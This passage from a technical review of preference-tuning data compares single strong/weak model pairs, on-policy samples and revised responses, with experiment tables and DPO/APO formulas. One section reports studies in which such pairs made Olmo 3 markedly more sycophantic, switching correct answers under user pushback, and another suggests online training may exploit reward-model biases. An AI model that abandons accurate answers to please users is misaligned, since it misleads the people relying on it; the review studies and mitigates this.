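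In both designs, the label can be predicted from which models wrote the two answers. With seven writers, each model's answers are either always preferred or always rejected. With nine, the middle tier's answers appear on both sides, but a policy that could recognise every writer could still rank each pair correctly by tier. A larger pool makes this harder to learn, but not impossible. If a judge picks the preferred answer, the writers no longer determine the label, because the judge sometimes prefers the weaker model's answer.

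The judge is also the main reason the gap between single pairs and the original data is hard to interpret. The two conditions differ in who wrote the responses, how many writers there were, and whether anyone compared the answers, so the 4.80 points can't be attributed to diversity alone. Curci and colleagues also didn't test the shortcut directly by changing the style of the responses while keeping their content, which they argued was impractical on such a varied dataset.

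The largest model Curci and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters. Training on single-pair data was also very sensitive to the learning rate, and high rates pushed some models below their starting scores. For this data, they tried much lower rates, down to one hundredth of the highest rate they tried on the original data. This was fairer than using the same rates for both, but some of the near-zero changes in score may come from models that training hardly changed.

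### Why Olmo 3 gained from such pairs

The limit on model size doesn't explain Olmo 3's gain, since its 7B model is within the range that Curci and colleagues tested. The mixture of data in Olmo 3 Instruct doesn't explain it either, because Olmo 3 Think improved with single pairs alone.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. Olmo 3 Think improved in mathematics and coding but lost 4.5 points on IFEval. For Curci and colleagues' four chat models, IFEval, one of seven benchmarks, accounts for just over half of the gap between single pairs and the judged pool. So single pairs did little to improve instruction-following in either study. The results still differ on mathematics, where Curci and colleagues' models gained almost nothing.

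The reasoning in the responses may explain more of the difference. Olmo 3 Think learned from pairs in which both models' responses included their reasoning, whereas Curci and colleagues had turned reasoning off. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined what a model learns from such pairs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron reasoning model on mathematics problems, with responses from several sources. Training it to prefer the responses of s1-7B, a small reasoning model, to those of the weaker s1-3B worked about as well as training it to prefer DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to its incorrect ones, although nobody had checked the s1 answers. SFT on s1-7B's responses made the model worse.

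Lee and colleagues then kept using s1-3B to write the rejected responses, but used stronger and stronger models to write the chosen ones. Scores in mathematics hardly changed, but scores in science and coding rose steadily. They also had a language model rate every response from 1 to 5 on five aspects of its reasoning. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses in step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before) grew from 0.96 with s1-7B to 2.08 with a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron, and the other four gaps grew too. The responses may also have diverged in style, so the trend doesn't prove that coherence produced the gains.

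In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, one model, Nemotron-4B, wrote both responses in each pair, which removes differences between writers. The table gives the science score for all four combinations, but the average mathematics score only where they state which combination it belongs to. The untrained model scored about 71.1% in mathematics.

| Chosen / rejected answer | Mathematics | Science |
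|---|---|---|
| Correct / incorrect | 73.0% | 57.26% |
| Correct / correct | between the two | 56.72% |
| Incorrect / incorrect | 71.9% | 57.09% |
| Incorrect / correct | between the two | 56.63% |

Correct answers helped only a little, and Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning. Their results make this uncertain, because the model also improved when the labels favoured wrong answers over right ones. They also don't describe a rule for deciding which response was better when both answers were right or both were wrong. Some of the gain may come from DPO on this kind of text, whatever the labels are.

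Selecting pairs by coherence gave stronger evidence that it matters. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap on any one aspect gave about the same score on hard mathematics as training on all 16,500 pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B, roughly 60%. Step coherence was the most consistently good criterion. Without a random 5,000 for comparison, the result partly shows that 5,000 pairs are enough.

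If coherence matters, long reasoning from Qwen3-0.6B should contain many faulty steps, which would give Olmo 3 something to learn besides layout. Short answers from the strong and weak models would differ less in this way. This explanation doesn't account for Geng and colleagues' result with Tülu 3, whose chosen responses came from an ordinary chat model. Curci and colleagues did not repeat their comparison with the reasoning left in, so the contradiction is unresolved.

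### Sycophancy that the pairs don't show

Olmo 3's pairs also unintentionally made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B Instruct 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with messages such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

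Most of the increase came from the single-pair half of the data. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%, while the half judged by GPT-4.1 produced less than half the full dataset's increase. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making Qwen3-0.6B's responses the chosen ones, the rate dropped to 0.6%. They repeated the experiment on Tülu 3. Its original judged data had slightly reduced sycophancy, but the same prompts with responses from the two Qwen3 models more than doubled it.

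Qwen3-32B gives in to the same challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 policies on different pairs of writers and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the policies' sycophancy. Pan and colleagues' formula, in which the policy learns the ratio between the two writers, would suggest this result. But larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so the ratio also tracks the gap in ability. Six of the 11 challenges also tell the model to correct itself, try again or acknowledge a mistake, so a policy that had become more obedient would also give in more often.

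The pairs contain hardly any sycophancy. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 involve a user correcting a fact, and those corrections were usually justified. A language model rated every pair and labelled 5.93% of chosen responses and 6.41% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. Curci and colleagues' formula gives an accuracy of 0.502 for those rates, with agreement very slightly favouring the rejected response. A developer who checked the data for agreement with the user would have found no reason to worry.

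Fel, Kowal and colleagues reproduced the finding in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026). Their judge labelled under 1% of the data as sycophantic, and more of those responses were rejected than chosen. Removing the 30,000 pairs that their best detector ranked highest reduced sycophancy only slightly. Blank and colleagues had removed up to 60,000 pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method and seen little effect, although the method had worked for harmful requests in OLMo 2.

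Blank and colleagues also replaced DPO's loss function with those of six other preference methods, including IPO and SimPO, and all produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. SFT on the chosen responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, which suggests that the contrast between the writers matters more than the chosen text.

Fel and colleagues had more success by finding a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to sycophancy and adding a penalty whenever the reward margin relied on it. With the pairs unchanged, Olmo 3 7B stayed close to its pre-DPO sycophancy rate and kept nearly all of the benchmark gains. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

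## The model's own samples against responses from other models

The claim that a policy learns more from its own samples than from other models' responses is based largely on two 2024 studies. Both mainly compared fresh samples with older ones rather than testing whether another model could write better pairs.

### Fresh samples against stale ones

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when it helps to keep sampling from the current policy and when it helps to lower the probability of bad responses, which they call a negative gradient. Ordinary DPO has a negative gradient but no new sampling, while SFT on the chosen responses has neither.

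The first experiment used a toy problem in which the policy reads one token and writes ten, from a vocabulary of 100. The reward is the average of the tokens' known scores. The reference policy rarely used the best tokens in one version of the problem and often used them in the other. For the same total number of samples, policies that drew small batches from their latest version learned faster than policies that drew large batches and kept training on them as they went stale. Stale samples did much less harm when the best tokens were already common.

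The next tests used language models, with length as the reward so that the true goal was known. The policy, however, learned from a reward model trained on preference pairs.

| Test | Preferred response | Source of the pairs | Effect of fresher samples | DPO against SFT on chosen responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shorter one | Close to the policy's own text | Better | DPO much better |
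| Mode Length | The one nearer the average length | Close to the policy's own text | Little difference | About equal |
| Skew Length | The shorter one | 95% cut short at random, 5% policy samples | Better, with larger gaps | DPO much better |

The sampling results come mostly from reinforcement-learning methods, but Tajwar and colleagues also tried DPO on fresh pairs ranked by a reward model. In the Min Length and Skew Length tests, this version learned faster and reached better results than DPO on fixed pairs, and it also outperformed reinforcement learning. In the Mode Length test, all the methods performed about the same.

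Their explanation compares two ways of measuring the distance between the policy π and the ideal policy π*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^*)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right]$$

SFT on good responses minimises a distance that is large if the policy misses any kind of good response, so the policy spreads its probability over all of them. On-policy reinforcement learning minimises a different distance, which is large if the policy generates bad responses, so the policy can concentrate its probability on a few good ones. Tajwar and colleagues call this behaviour mode-seeking. They argue that a negative gradient has a similar effect through squeezing, which helps only if the response the policy already favours is good. Fresh sampling helps catch a bad favoured response,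 because that response soon appears among the samples and gets a low score.

These experiments provide little evidence about responses from other models. In a test on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of chat instructions, the fixed pairs were samples from the starting policy, so they would count as on-policy under the usual definition. Length is also an unusually easy reward to optimise, because a policy can approach very short answers gradually, and each slightly shorter sample gets a slightly higher reward. There may be no such gradual path to the right answer about stale bread if no sample mentions starch.

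### Explanations for the online advantage

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why fresh samples help. They trained a "golden" model with 11 billion parameters on an existing preference dataset, then relabelled every pair with it and used these labels in place of human judgements. They trained an offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they trained a smaller preference model to predict the golden labels and used it to judge new pairs sampled from the policy at every step. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used IPO, the loss with a target margin, and all their preference information came from the same golden labels.

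On all four datasets, the online policy generally won more often than the offline policy at the same distance from its starting point, and its best result was higher. It did so with only one setting, whereas the offline results came from a search over several. The gap was widest for summaries and helpful dialogue.

One possible explanation was data coverage, since an online policy changes as it learns and so may see a wider range of responses. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in order would have reproduced the online run, but the policy trained on shuffled pairs did little better than one trained on the original offline pairs, except on data from Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that training can use slightly out-of-date samples.

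Poor responses in the original data were another possible explanation, so Tang and colleagues replaced both responses in each pair with samples from the fully trained online policy, which had a very high win rate. They labelled the new pairs with the golden model. A policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model.

They also found that the smaller preference model classified 70–90% of its training pairs correctly, while the offline policy, used as a classifier, peaked at about 70%. But offline policies that classified more accurately did not write better responses. This result is about how well each policy judged pairs, so it doesn't show that the quality of the training labels is unimportant.

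Tang and colleagues also tested whether the loss or the size of the policy explained the advantage of online training. When they replaced IPO with SFT on the better response of each pair, the advantage remained on two of three datasets. But with SFT, training on the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training, so coverage may explain the advantage under that loss. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as the policy grew to 11 billion parameters.

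Tang and colleagues varied the source of the offline pairs, using responses from the SFT model and from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 training steps. Pairs with one response from the SFT model and one from the 800-step policy worked about as well as the original dataset, which was close to the SFT model's text because the model had trained on it. Pairs with both responses from the online policy did worse, even when one came from the much better-trained 4,000-step version. Tang and colleagues conclude that closeness to the starting policy matters most.

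But the 800-step policy was better than the SFT model, so it presumably generated most of the chosen responses in the successful mixed pairs. Using a better response from another model therefore did no harm when the rejected response was one the model being trained might generate. The 800-step policy was also closely related to the SFT model, and its responses were probably similar in style. In Yan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, by contrast, pairing textbook solutions with the model's own brought almost no benefit.

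Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that fresh samples only partly explain why iterative DPO outperforms offline DPO. They trained two small Pythia models on HH prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. DPO with three rounds of new samples beat DPO on fixed pairs, but it also used a separate preference model to label the new samples. This preference model judged generated responses more accurately than a DPO policy's implicit reward did, although both were trained on the same pairs from the same checkpoint.

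Their own method draws no new samples. It mixes a preference model's probabilities into the labels of the existing pairs, so a label might become 80% instead of 100%. They report results comparable to those of DPO with repeated sampling, in about 42% less training time. Labels below 100% also give the loss a finite best margin, which is 1.4 for a label of 80%. Some of the gain may therefore come from limiting the margin rather than from more accurate labels.

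### The best and nearly the worst of 64 samples

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested on-policy pairs in several languages. They translated 20,000 English prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. EuroLLM-9B and the smaller aya-3B each generated 64 responses to every prompt, and a reward model trained only on English preferences scored them.

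The chosen response was the one with the highest reward. For the rejected response, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the 64 rewards, R, and used

$$y_l=\arg\min_y\,\big|R(x,y)-(\mu_x-2\sigma_x)\big|$$

If the rewards follow a normal distribution, only about 1.5 of the 64 samples fall below this point, so the rule usually picks one of the worst few responses while avoiding an extreme outlier. The rule comes from an earlier English-only study, which found that it worked better than rejecting the worst sample. In one example, the chosen response answered a question about a drain plug, while the rejected one changed the subject to self-driving vehicles.

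The models then trained for one epoch on either a single language or all seven together, which gives 14 settings per model. They were evaluated with EuroEval on 32 datasets covering reading, knowledge and language use. The table shows the average changes across the 14 settings, calculated from the paper's rounded scores. It also includes a test in which EuroLLM-9B trained on aya-3B's responses.

| Training | EuroLLM-9B: change | Settings improved | aya-3B: change | Settings improved |
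|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the dataset's responses | −4.67 | 1 of 14 | −6.20 | 0 of 14 |
| SFT on the model's own best sample | −0.43 | 5 of 14 | −6.73 | 0 of 14 |
| DPO on the model's own pairs | +0.55 | 10 of 14 | +0.06 | 7 of 14 |
| SFT on aya-3B's best sample | −5.71 | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| DPO on aya-3B's pairs | +0.14 | 8 of 14 | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues report that DPO improved aya-3B in 11 of 14 settings, but their results table shows gains in only seven, none above 0.6 points. DPO on aya-3B's own samples therefore left its EuroEval scores almost unchanged. The paper's count of ten improved settings for EuroLLM-9B is correct.

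SFT did much more damage than DPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites existing abilities, and argue that DPO avoids it by learning from the contrast between responses. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it was 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO. Zhang and colleagues chose these values after searching over learning rates.

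The gains were clearer for open-ended questions. On m-ArenaHard, a multilingual version of Arena-Hard, a judge model compared each DPO model's responses with those of its starting version. With a Qwen model as judge, EuroLLM-9B's length-controlled win rates ranged from 53.8% to 58.4% across the seven languages, and aya-3B's from 55.5% to 66.3%. The reward model was also built on a Qwen model, so it and the judge may share some preferences. With a Mistral model as judge, EuroLLM-9B still won in every language, but aya-3B fell below 50% in Danish and English.

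The paper's summaries of these results don't agree either. The abstract reports 28 wins out of 30 across 15 languages, while the introduction says both models won in all 11 languages. In the detailed results for the seven main languages, 26 of the 28 win rates are above 50%, one of them only 50.4%. EuroLLM-9B also won in four less widely used languages, for which the paper reports no aya-3B results.

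### EuroLLM on another model's responses

EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points in any setting when trained on aya-3B's pairs instead of its own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that which model generated the data matters, not its quality, and say that the effect appears whichever model supplies the outside responses.

The experiment doesn't support either claim. The only outside model it used was aya-3B, which is a third of EuroLLM-9B's size and earned lower average rewards in every language. Replacing EuroLLM's responses with aya-3B's therefore changed the source of the responses and lowered their quality at the same time. The result can't show that on-policy data beats better data from another model, because EuroLLM was never trained on better data.

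The contrast within each pair may have changed as well. Zhang and colleagues sampled from aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM-9B. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at 0.1 many of the 64 responses to a prompt may be nearly identical. The chosen and rejected responses would then differ less. The paper shows a similar spread of rewards for both models, but it pools all the prompts, so the spread within each prompt could still be narrower for aya-3B.

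EuroLLM's own pairs also had a small advantage, averaging 0.4 points, and aya-3B's pairs did better in four of the 14 settings. Several of the largest changes came from single datasets. Almost all of the 1.7-point gain in Danish from aya-3B's pairs came from a test of word meanings, where the score rose from 45.0 to 56.0. EuroLLM's largest gain from its own pairs, 3.6 points in Italian, came mainly from a 9.4-point rise on one knowledge test. A similar fall on one Spanish test explains a 1.3-point loss.

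The results are more consistent for German, English, French and Dutch, where EuroLLM's own pairs did better in all eight settings, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. This is some evidence that a model learns slightly more from its own samples than from those of a weaker model.

Responses from a stronger outside model would make a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues could have used Gemma 3 12B, which was already an opponent in their m-ArenaHard evaluation. Before DPO, EuroLLM-9B won only 10–17% of comparisons against it. If EuroLLM had improved more from training on its own pairs than on Gemma's, this would have been good evidence that the source of a response can matter more than its quality. In other experiments, covered later, training on better outside responses gives better results than training on the model's own.

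### One batch against continuous sampling

Zhang and colleagues also compared their single batch of samples with online DPO, which keeps drawing new responses as the policy changes. They tested EuroLLM-9B on Danish only, with 16 samples per prompt in the online run to save compute. Training on the fixed batch raised the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps, and the gain lasted. The online run stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and was less stable.

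Zhang and colleagues suggest that online training let the policy exploit the reward model's biases, because each update changed the responses that the reward model would score next. This is possible, but they don't report whether the policy's reward rose while its benchmark scores stayed flat, which would be a sign of this. Drawing 16 samples instead of 64 also usually leaves a smaller gap between the best and worst responses. They call the result suggestive.

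The EuroEval result conflicts less with the 2024 experiments than it appears to. Tang and colleagues judged responses with the golden model whose labels had trained the online policy's preference model, so they measured how well the policy learned the preferences its training signal was designed to capture. EuroEval mostly tests knowledge and comprehension, which the reward model may capture poorly. Continuous sampling could raise a policy's reward faster without improving its answers to EuroEval's questions.

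### Why the model's own pairs can help

One proposed advantage of on-policy pairs is that both responses share a style, so they differ mainly in what the ranker measures. Pan and colleagues' formula for the ideal policy makes this precise. Suppose the starting policy writes every sample and the ranker selects by reward R alone. The chance that the policy writes a particular response and the ranker then chooses it is the response's original probability multiplied by some function g of its reward. The same holds for rejection, with another function h. Dividing one by the other cancels the original probability:

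$$\hat r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,g(R)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,h(R)}+\text{constant}=\log\frac{g(R)}{h(R)}+\text{constant}$$

If the developer keeps the best and worst of n samples from the same model, the last logarithm is (n − 1) log(F/(1 − F)), where F is the fraction of samples with a lower reward. With five samples, the logarithm is 5.5 for a response with a higher reward than 80% of samples and 0 for one at the median. An opening such as "Certainly" affects this value only if it affects the reward. If the preferred and rejected responses come from different models, the models' habits don't cancel, so such an opening can affect the logarithm even when it doesn't affect the reward.

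However, style also cancels out when one outside model writes both responses, so this advantage comes from using a single writer, whether or not that writer is the policy. Both responses in each aya-3B pair had aya-3B's style, which may be one reason DPO on those pairs did almost no harm to EuroLLM-9B. SFT on aya-3B's best samples, with no second response to offset that style, lowered scores by 5.7 points.

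Sampling responses from the policy has a further advantage, since the rejected ones contain mistakes the policy actually makes. If the policy's usual answer is that bread goes stale because it dries out, its samples will include that error, and a good ranker will reject it. A different model might generate an answer that attributes staleness to the yeast. Training against that answer does little for a policy that would never have generated it, and it can shift probability towards "it dries out". This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting policy, although no experiment here isolates error correction as the cause.

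On-policy pairs can still contain surface shortcuts, and the multilingual pairs in *CROCO* had one that didn't come from the ranker. The chosen and rejected responses could be in different languages, and the prompt was always in the language of the chosen one, so a policy could often identify the chosen response from the prompt's language. Answering in the prompt's language is useful, but learning to do so doesn't teach a policy which answer is better. When Zhang and colleagues put the prompt in the rejected response's language instead, EuroLLM's scores fell in six of the seven languages, by up to 4.7 points.

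If the policy never generates a fact, even 64 samples from it won't contain that fact, but revising one of them could add it while keeping most of the policy's wording.

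## Revised versions of the model's own responses

A reviser starts from the policy's draft and changes only part of it. The table shows how a policy, a reviser and a teacher might answer the question "Where should I keep bread?"

| Writer | Response |
|---|---|
| Policy (draft) | Keep bread in the fridge. The cold slows staling, so the loaf stays soft for longer. |
| Reviser | Keep bread out of the fridge. The cold speeds staling, so the loaf stays soft for longer at room temperature. |
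| Teacher | Great question! It's best to avoid the fridge. • **Counter:** keeps a loaf soft for two or three days • **Freezer:** ideal for longer storage • **Fridge:** the cold makes starch recrystallise faster |

The draft is wrong, since bread goes stale faster in a fridge than at room temperature. The revision corrects this by changing a few words. The teacher's response also corrects it, but opens with a compliment, uses a list with bold headings and is nearly twice as long as the draft. If the draft is the rejected response in both pairs, the revision differs from it mainly in the correction. With the teacher's response, the policy could widen the margin just as well by learning the compliment, the list or the extra length.

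Jaccard similarity gives a rough measure of this. It is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. The draft shares 12 of 20 words (60%) with its revision and 7 of 34 (21%) with the teacher's response.

### A stronger model as the reviser

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues tested revised responses in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), using a method called CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). Llama 3 8B Instruct answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo revised the answers. They instructed GPT-4 Turbo to make each answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that needed no correction. The revision became the chosen response and the original answer became the rejected one. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo kept the outline of an answer and corrected a count of Parisian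 restaurants from two to three.

Three other datasets used the same 32,000 prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo picked the better of two answers by Llama. The second reused answers from other models that had already been judged in UltraFeedback. In the third, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch, and Llama's answer was again the rejected one.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each dataset for 18 epochs and tested it after every epoch on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version, which has different questions. The table gives the largest gain after any epoch, in percentage points, with June first and August second. APO-zero and APO-down are two alternatives to the DPO loss, explained below.

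| Chosen response | Jaccard similarity | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answer, picked by a judge | 18% | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 | −1.95 / 2.85 |
| Llama's own answer, picked by a judge | 39% | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 | 0.65 / 4.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision (CLAIR) | 43% | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 | 0.65 / 2.70 |
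| GPT-4 Turbo's answer from scratch | 24% | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 | 2.45 / 5.05 |

The last two rows are the clearest comparison, because in both GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses and Llama wrote the rejected ones. DPO on the revisions scored higher than DPO on answers written from scratch, by 5.6 points in June and 8.2 in August.

Poor writing can't easily explain the harm from the answers written from scratch, because SFT on them improved Llama more than SFT on the revisions did. They harmed Llama only when DPO contrasted them with its own drafts. This supports D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' explanation that the loss exploits any difference between the two responses, and that fewer of the differences in a revised pair are irrelevant. Pan and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of contrast mainly to better chosen responses, which a later section discusses.

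Revisions have less of an advantage over pairs of Llama's own answers. Those pairs were almost as similar in wording, and with DPO they gave better results on both the June and August question sets, though by only 0.15 points in August. CLAIR did better only with APO-zero, by 3.0 points in June and 0.6 in August. Its June result closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo, but came from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen using the same questions. Averaged over all the checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 points in June and 4.39 in August, compared with 0.02 and 2.19 for Llama's own answers.

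Just over half of the 7.65-point gain came from trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

Length also remained a shortcut in the revised pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded revisions that changed a draft's length too much, yet DPO on the remaining pairs made Llama's AlpacaEval answers 966 characters longer, a larger increase than with any of the other datasets. An instruction to make an answer clearer and more engaging encourages additions, and 18 epochs give the policy plenty of time to learn a small, consistent difference in length.

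Narrower rewriting instructions might help keep an intended correction separate from changes in tone, detail and length. To this end, *StageWell* (2026), a Chinese corpus of supportive conversations, has a rewriter improve only one named quality of a response at a time and preserve the rest.

### Anchored preference optimisation

DPO rewards a larger gap between the two responses without fixing where either one should end up. Anchored preference optimisation (APO) gives each response a direction. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues define two versions, written here with the implicit rewards r_w and r_l of the chosen and rejected responses:

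$$\mathcal L_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

APO-zero uses separate loss terms to raise the likelihood of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. Each term's gradient scales with σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which is 0.25 when the response's reward r is zero and shrinks as r moves away from zero in either direction.

Suppose that training has lowered the reward of the rejected response, the model's own draft, to −5 while the chosen response's reward is still 0. The DPO margin is then 5, so the gradient weight on both responses has fallen to 0.007 and DPO barely pushes the chosen response up any further. APO-zero also gives the rejected response a weight of only 0.007, but it still pushes the chosen response up with the full 0.25, so suppressing the draft doesn't by itself exhaust the training signal.

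APO-down is for chosen responses that are worse than what the policy already writes. The first term of its loss lowers the chosen response's log-probability, and the second widens the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. At the start of training, the two terms' effects on the chosen response cancel, so only the rejected response's log-probability falls. As the margin grows, the second term weakens and the chosen response's log-probability falls too, though by less than the rejected one's.

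The results partly match this reasoning. APO-down did best on the UltraFeedback pairs, where models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred answers, and APO-zero did best on the revisions. However, training with APO-zero on answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch still made Llama worse, so raising the probability of a better response isn't enough if the two responses also differ in too many irrelevant ways.

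Revised pairs may need protection against likelihood displacement (a fall in the chosen response's probability) more than most pairs do, because it is more likely when the two responses are similar. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one remedy, DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than under the reference model. On held-out pairs in the CLAIR experiment, DPO first gave both responses high rewards, as APO-zero did, and later gave both low rewards, as APO-down did. Training on the revised pairs with APO-down harmed the model, which may be why DPO did so much worse than APO-zero on the June questions.

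The revisions were also less on-policy than their wording suggests. Llama gave its own drafts a high probability but gave the revisions a low one, similar to that of the answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch. A few unexpected words are enough to lower a response's probability this much. The gap was so large that the drafts remained more probable than the revisions even after training. The two GPT-4 Turbo datasets had similar probabilities and similar changes in reward during training, but opposite effects on accuracy. Low probability therefore can't by itself explain why training on the answers from scratch reduced accuracy, although it does leave the margin more room to grow.

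### A trained reviser for small models

A smaller open model can also serve as the reviser. In *ReAlign*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained one from Llama 3 8B Instruct to help policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they collected five answers from each of four strong open models and ranked all 20 with the reward model ArmoRM. They first used SFT to teach the reviser to turn the lowest-ranked answer into the highest-ranked one. They then gave it answers from partway down the ranking and used a DPO-style loss to train it to prefer writing a slightly better answer to a slightly worse one.

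For each prompt, the policy then wrote several responses and the reviser revised each of them. ArmoRM picked the best and worst originals, p_w and p_l, and the best and worst revisions, r_w and r_l. Writing m(context; chosen, rejected) for the reward margin, the policy's loss was

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(m(x;\,p_w,p_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(m(x,p_w;\,r_w,r_l)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary DPO on the policy's own samples. In the second term, the reviser wrote both responses, and the policy sees its own best draft in the prompt along with the question, so it learns to prefer a good revision of that draft to a bad one. This differs from CLAIR, where the rejected response is the draft itself and the policy sees only the question.

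Chen and colleagues argue that revised pairs suit a small policy better because the two responses have more similar probabilities. They subtracted the log-probability of the rejected response from that of the chosen one, both under the reference model. The mean difference was −81.7 for pairs from the strong models, 8.0 for the policy's own pairs and 19.2 for revised pairs with the draft in the prompt. The standard deviations were 254.7, 99.8 and 135.1, so individual pairs varied widely around these means.

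These figures are not reward margins, which are all zero when DPO begins. Chen and colleagues say the large negative values let off-policy pairs dominate the gradient. That argument fits SimPO better than DPO, because SimPO has no reference model to cancel the gap.

The table compares three ways of training with DPO. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and Arena-Hard figures are win rates adjusted for style.

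| Policy | Benchmark | Own samples | Strong models' responses | ReAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.2% | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard | 22.9% | 23.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.8% | 37.7% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Arena-Hard | 38.2% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AlpacaEval 2 | 16.0% | 20.4% | 25.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Arena-Hard | 7.0% | 7.5% | 9.3% |

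ReAlign scored highest in every row except Qwen's on Arena-Hard, where training on the model's own samples scored 2.7 points higher. Chen and colleagues suggest that on-policy training works better once a model can write good samples.

Some of the advantage over the model's own samples may come from an extra stage of training. Chen and colleagues describe SFT on strong responses before DPO for the off-policy runs and for ReAlign, but not for the on-policy runs. This extra stage can matter a good deal. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) reports that DPO on a teacher's correct mathematics solutions matched or beat SFT for most student models, but left Gemma 2 2B close to where it began. The students that failed to benefit were those that gave the teacher's solutions the lowest probability, and SFT beforehand could make DPO work for them.

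A second set of runs on Llama 3.2 3B separates the effects of the reviser and of the draft in the prompt.

| Source of the outside pairs | Policy's own pairs added | Draft in prompt | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models | No | No | 45.7% |
| Reviser | No | No | 48.0% |
| Reviser | No | Yes | 47.6% |
| Strong models | Yes | No | 44.7% |
| Strong models | Yes | Yes | 45.5% |
| Reviser | Yes | No | 47.7% |
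| Reviser | Yes | Yes | 50.2% |

Revised responses beat the strong models' responses in all three matched comparisons, by 2.3 to 4.6 points. Showing the policy its draft added 2.5 points when the training also included the policy's own pairs, but made no real difference without those pairs.

The revised responses may have had an advantage because the same reviser wrote both responses in each pair, rather than because they stayed close to the draft. The reviser's habits therefore largely cancelled out, whereas the best and worst of the strong models' 20 answers often came from different models. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by taking both responses in each pair from the same strong model.

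The reviser does not have to be larger than the policy. When Chen and colleagues trained a 3B reviser for the 3B policy, the resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 35.9%, as judged by GPT-4o, compared with 36.1% using the 8B reviser. The 3B reviser was still a separate model, though, and it had learned from the answers of models, the largest of which was at least 40 times its size.

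### Revisions that the model writes itself

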